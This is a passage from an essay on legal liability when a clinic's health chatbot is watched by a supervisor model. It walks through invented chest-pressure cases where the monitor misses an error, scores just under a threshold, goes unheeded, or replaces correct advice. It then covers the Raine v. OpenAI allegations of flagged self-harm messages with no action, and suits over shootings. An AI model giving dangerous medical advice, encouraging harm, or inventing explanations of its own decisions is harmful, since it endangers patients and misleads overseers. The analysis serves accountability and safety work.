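The reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada is still useful to patients. The correct refund policy was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal member saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. A clinic could expect a similar answer if its chatbot recommended antacids for chest pain and the clinic argued that its website said to call an ambulance. Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. A patient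 would have to prove a medical injury, which is much harder to prove than a lost fare.

### What legal scholars disagree about

Glenn Cohen stresses how hard such cases may be for patients to prove, while Michelle Mello stresses that courts can handle them. A supervisor model gives both views some support because it creates a second record of the conversation and a design that experts can test, but also adds another company that can deny having caused the harm. The EU has dealt with the difficulty of proof through disclosure and presumptions. US patients can also obtain disclosure during a lawsuit, but they have no comparable general presumption for complex software.

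Scholars also disagree about whether some medical work should go to AI. Sara Gerke's group would leave monitoring and reassessing patients to licensed professionals, while Mello saw meaningful safeguards in Utah's agreement with Doctronic. If a court agreed with Gerke's group, a clinic could be negligent simply for letting a chatbot do that work, however good its supervisor model was. The case would instead depend on whether the safeguards had worked for this patient if the court found safeguards like Utah's sufficient in principle.

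*Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the malpractice rules for AI in care decisions as not yet fully settled, and suggests that the malpractice cover in Doctronic's pilot may influence how courts assign responsibility. According to Tanner, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said in October 2026 that Utah was considering shared liability. Until a legislature or an appeal court decides otherwise, a US clinic should plan on being the first party a patient sues.

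## Reconstructing an error and dividing responsibility for it

By the time the patient sues, much of the evidence may be gone. Developers retire old models, servers delete logs on a schedule, and staff may have changed the threshold the next morning without recording the old one. Suppose the clinic hears on Tuesday that the man with chest pressure had a heart attack on Monday night. It should first make sure that he is getting care and that the chatbot isn't giving anyone else the same advice, and then start saving records that day.

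### What to save

The clinic should keep:

- the whole conversation with its timestamps, including drafts the patient never saw and anything else his screen displayed
- the exact versions of both models and their base models, with their instructions, settings and any records they looked up
- the supervisor model's score and verdict at every turn, including checks that timed out
- the thresholds and fixed triggers in force at that minute, and recent changes to them
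- every alert, with the times when the system sent it, a device received it and a person opened it
- what the nurse saw and did, who else was on duty, and how many alerts were waiting.

The developers will hold some of these records, so the clinic should ask them in writing the same day to suspend automatic deletion. US courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence when it should expect a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but patients usually have years to sue.

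Someone also has to check that the companies' clocks agree. If one log shows a block at 22:01:05 and another shows the reply leaving at 22:01:07, a three-second error in either clock could reverse the order. The nurse should write an account before reading the transcript, because afterwards it is hard to separate what they knew that night from what they learned later.

### Replaying the case

A single replay proves little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the supervisor model lets this antacid draft through one time in ten. An investigator who replays it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing it blocked every time, and might wrongly conclude that the log is faulty. In 200 replays the draft would pass about 20 times, and the investigator could then estimate that the true rate is between roughly 7% and 15%.

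These replays should use the saved draft. If the chatbot writes a new draft each time, nobody can tell which of the two models changed the result. Measuring how often the chatbot recommends an antacid requires separate replays that start from the patient's message.

If the draft passes in 190 of 200 replays, the supervisor model has a blind spot that a test before launch should have found. If it passes in only 20, the model usually detects the danger, and the weakness is that the design relied on one check. Requiring the draft to pass three checks would then have reduced the chance of a miss from one in ten to one in 1,000. With the blind spot, the draft would still pass all three about 86% of the time.

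The investigator can then change one thing at a time, for example by adding the patient's message to the supervisor model's input. If the supervisor now blocks the draft in 195 of 200 replays, the missing message matters more than the choice of model.

Establishing what the system did that night requires the log, because a replay shows only how the system tends to behave. If the developer has retired the model, a replay on its successor is weak evidence. Asking the model why it approved the draft is no substitute for the log, because the model has no memory of the decision and will only generate a plausible explanation.

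### Asking what each layer could have changed

The investigator next asks, for each layer, whether the man would have escaped harm if that layer had worked properly and everything else had stayed the same. The answer may be yes for several layers, since a better draft, a block or a timely phone call might each have prevented it. Each such failure is a cause, but that doesn't show that anyone was careless.

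Timing can rule out a layer of oversight as a cause of harm. If the patient collapsed at 22:10, a nurse who had until 22:15 to open the alert could not have helped him, however badly they handled it.

When two layers fail, examining them one at a time can make it look as if neither failure mattered. Suppose the supervisor model could only send alerts, it missed the error, and nobody was on duty to read alerts. Its developer can argue that an alert would have gone unread, and the clinic can argue that a nurse would have had no alert to read. Both are correct, because fixing either layer alone would not have changed the outcome. Law students study the same problem using the example of a car with faulty brakes whose driver never tries to brake, and courts have not settled on one answer. The investigator should therefore also ask what would have happened if both layers had worked.

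### Four versions of the chest-pressure case

People are starting to file court complaints with similar facts. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A clinic's supervised system would raise more questions about who did what than a general chatbot like ChatGPT does. All the details in the four versions below are invented.

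#### The supervisor model misses the error

The supervisor model rates the antacid draft as safe, and the man receives it. The chatbot's developer is a likely defendant because its product wrote the reply. The supervisor model's developer is also a likely defendant, particularly if it never tested the model on heart symptoms. The clinic could be liable if it skipped its own test of the two models together or launched the chatbot despite a bad result.

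The deciding evidence is how often the supervisor model misses this chatbot's errors about heart symptoms (its conditional miss rate) and a record of what the supervisor received. The supervisor's developer can best defend itself by showing that it reported the miss rate honestly and that the clinic's set-up didn't send the patient's message to the supervisor. The clinic can answer a negligence claim by showing that the two models passed a careful test together and that it repeated the test after every update. If both models share a base model, the patient's lawyer will want to know who approved the pairing, since related models may miss the same errors.

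#### The score falls just under the threshold

The draft scores 0.9%, below the 1% threshold, so the main question is who chose that threshold. At most clinics that would be the medical director, but it could be the developer if the clinic never changed the default.

The record of the threshold decision matters most here, especially if someone raised the threshold the week before to shorten the queue. If the scores were poorly calibrated and ran five times too low, a score of 0.9% meant a real risk of 4.5%, and a developer that sold the scores as probabilities shares the fault. Rerunning the case might show the score varying between 0.6% and 1.4%, which would mean that whether he got help depended on chance.

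The clinic's best defence is that every threshold leaves some patients just below it, and that a lower one would have helped fewer people because reviewers would have overlooked more alerts. The clinic needs measurements to support this. Even then, the defence is weak if the clinic had no fixed rule that sent patients with chest symptoms to a human whatever their score.

#### The reviewer does not act on the alert

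In this version the supervisor model can't hold back a reply. It sends an urgent alert at 22:01, the man reads the antacid advice, and no one calls him.

If the nurse opened the alert, read the patient's message and closed it, the nurse was probably negligent, and the clinic pays as the employer. If the alert was number 90 in a queue or went to an empty office, the clinic itself is at fault. The times of delivery and opening, the length of the queue and what the nurse's screen showed will usually show which happened. The nurse's best defence is that a competent colleague facing the same queue would have done the same.

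The supervisor model's developer has a strong defence because its product detected the danger. The patient could reply that the product raised so many false alarms that the alert was easy to miss, or that it should have blocked the draft instead of only flagging it. The chatbot's developer is still accountable for the draft, and may blame the nurse. That argument could reduce its share of the damages, but a court is unlikely to accept it as a complete defence, since overlooked alerts are foreseeable.

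#### The supervisor model replaces a correct reply

The chatbot drafts a message telling the user to call an ambulance. The supervisor model, which is instructed to remove individual medical advice, replaces it with a suggestion to book an appointment.

Whoever wrote or approved that order is probably responsible. That could be the supervisor model's developer, or a clinic that copied the order from a system like g-AMIE, where a physician gives the advice afterwards. The chatbot's developer has a strong defence, but only if someone saved the original draft, because if the system stores just the final reply, the chatbot will appear to have written the bad advice.

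The patient can also prove causation more easily here than in the other versions. Without the supervisor model, he would have read the right instruction, so its developer can't argue that the model merely failed to prevent the harm. The developer's best defence is that the model followed the clinic's order. Rerunning the supervisor on the saved draft, with and without that order, would test this defence.

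### Who pays when one company has no money

Suppose a court sets damages at $1,000,000 and assigns 40% of the fault to the chatbot's developer, 20% to the supervisor model's developer, 30% to the clinic and 10% to the nurse. The chatbot's developer is insolvent and has no insurance.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the patient loses the insolvent company's $400,000. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole sum from any of the solvent parties, who then divide it among themselves. A common method is to divide the missing $400,000 in proportion to their fault, here 20 to 30 to 10. The clinic pays half, or $200,000, in addition to its own $300,000.

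The last column adds an indemnification clause in which the clinic has agreed to pay any claims against the supervisor model's developer.

| | Fault | Each pays only its share | Any one can be made to pay all | The same, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's developer | 40% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Supervisor model's developer | 20% | $200,000 | $333,333 | $0 |
| Clinic | 30% | $300,000 | $500,000 | $833,333 |
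| Nurse | 10% | $100,000 | $166,667 | $166,667 |
| Patient receives | | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The clinic will normally pay the nurse's share as well, because it employs the nurse. In the last column, it then pays the entire $1,000,000 even though it is 30% at fault. If each party paid only its own share, the same clause would raise the clinic's payment from $300,000 to $500,000, or to $600,000 with the nurse's share included.

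Had the insolvent chatbot developer promised to cover all the clinic's losses, the promise would be worth almost nothing.

Many US states mix the two rules. California lets the patient collect all of his economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, from any liable party, but each party pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the damages were economic, the patient would lose 40% of the other $400,000 and receive $840,000. (These figures ignore the caps that some states put on malpractice damages.)

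### When a log counts against its owner

In the third version, the log that clears the supervisor model's developer also damages the clinic's case. It records an alert at 22:01, which shows that the system had detected the danger while there was still time to act. The clinic therefore cannot argue that nobody could have known about this patient, and it has to explain why nobody called him.

A court could well decide that an alert delivered to a clinic's staff gave the clinic notice, since clinics set up alerts to be told about problems. The model's detection alone isn't legal knowledge, because software isn't a person. A score stored in a database but sent to nobody is weaker evidence of what the clinic knew, though it may show what the clinic could easily have found out. Months of unanswered alerts are worse for the clinic than one, because they suggest that managers knew the service was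 failing and kept it running. In some states that could support punitive damages, which punish the defendant, on top of compensation for the patient.

The clinic can point out that most alerts are false. At the higher threshold in the illustrative service, only 27% were justified, so an alert meant that a patient might be in danger and needed checking. This argument helps a clinic that checked the alert and made a reasonable mistake, but not one that did not check the alert at all.

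#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. ChatGPT was a general chatbot, and no clinic had offered it to Adam as a health service, but the case is relevant because the parents' argument centers on automated checks of the conversations.

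Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, even though ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

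If these allegations are true, most of the case resembles the third version above, in which the supervising system detects danger and nothing effective follows. A threshold set slightly too high would not explain this, since 23 messages allegedly scored above 90%. But the complaint also alleges that the system failed to detect the danger in a photograph Adam uploaded hours before his death, which showed the means he would use and scored 0% for self-harm risk. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, so that the photograph would have been assessed alongside months of warnings.

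It also cites OpenAI's own documentation for a claim of up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. OpenAI's general-purpose moderation model did far worse in Verily's test, though the two results may cover different versions and measure different things. Even so, the 99.8% figure would make it harder for OpenAI to say that its alerts were too unreliable to act on.

The court will need to establish when the scores were produced, because outside developers can also use OpenAI's moderation tool, so anyone with a transcript can score it afterwards. Scores from a later run would show what the tool was able to detect, but only scores that OpenAI's systems recorded at the time can show what information the company had.

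OpenAI denies responsibility, saying in its November 2025 court filing that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to the filing, the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and he told it that people he had turned to for help ignored him. OpenAI also argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, since its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

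OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that these parts need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The counts of 377 flagged messages and 100 referrals could both be accurate. The parties would then dispute whether repeating a referral was a reasonable response to a growing number of warnings, and whether ending the conversations or alerting his parents would have saved him. A clinic would find the misuse defence much harder to make, because patients are expected to describe dangerous symptoms to a health chatbot.

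No verdict has settled these questions. In February 2026, against the parents' wishes, a judge combined *Raine* with similar suits in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) and paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported that four more families or individuals had sued in San Francisco in October and were expected to join the group, and that eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that on 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

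#### Two shootings

Lawsuits over two shootings show how much a flag can change the legal argument. A woman suing over the 2025 attack at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

The first half of that reply is harder to use in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports the allegation that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" and that OpenAI failed to tell the authorities. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing the Raines, says that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that Altman apologised publicly. Seven suits followed in April. Bond (2026) counted 30 more in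 September in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI can still argue that it had no duty to report the user, or that a report would not have prevented the attack.

### Does this exposure discourage monitoring?

A company's lawyer could unfortunately conclude from these cases that a chatbot without a supervisor model leaves no record of ignored warnings. A more cautious company might keep the model but delete its scores after a week, or raise the threshold to reduce the number of alerts. Or it might escalate everything to protect itself, which would overwhelm its reviewers and needlessly send many people's private conversations to strangers.

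The objection is weakest for a clinic, which owes its patients reasonable care whether or not it monitors the chatbot. Developers also take a risk by hiding logs, because EU law has a presumption against those that withhold evidence. Logs can also clear a party of blame, as they do for the supervisor model's developer in the third version and the chatbot's developer in the fourth. The incentive not to monitor is a more serious problem for a general wellness app, because monitoring may itself create a legal duty.

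Existing law removes part of the incentive. In US federal courts, a patient can't use a later safety improvement, such as the clinic lowering its threshold, to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. California's narrower rule doesn't cover strict product liability claims. That could matter in *Raine*, because after the suit OpenAI announced parental controls that include alerts when a teenager may be in distress.

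The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US health care providers report errors to patient safety organisations, which study them and advise on prevention. The Act largely shields the reports and analysis from use in lawsuits, but not the original medical records. In the chest-pressure case, the clinic could frankly discuss why its nurses overlook alerts, and the patient could still obtain the transcript, scores and alert times. But because the Act protects providers, a chatbot developer that isn't one may get no protection for its own analysis, even though it is often the only party that can explain the error.

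Aviation offers another precedent. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes. A similar scheme for health chatbots could collect near misses, such as a wrong reply about antacids that a nurse happened to catch, and warn other clinics that use the same pair of models.

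Any such protection should cover what people write after an error, but the patient should still be able to see the original logs. If a company could withhold the logs by attaching them to a report, a family like the Raines might never find out whether anyone had been warned.
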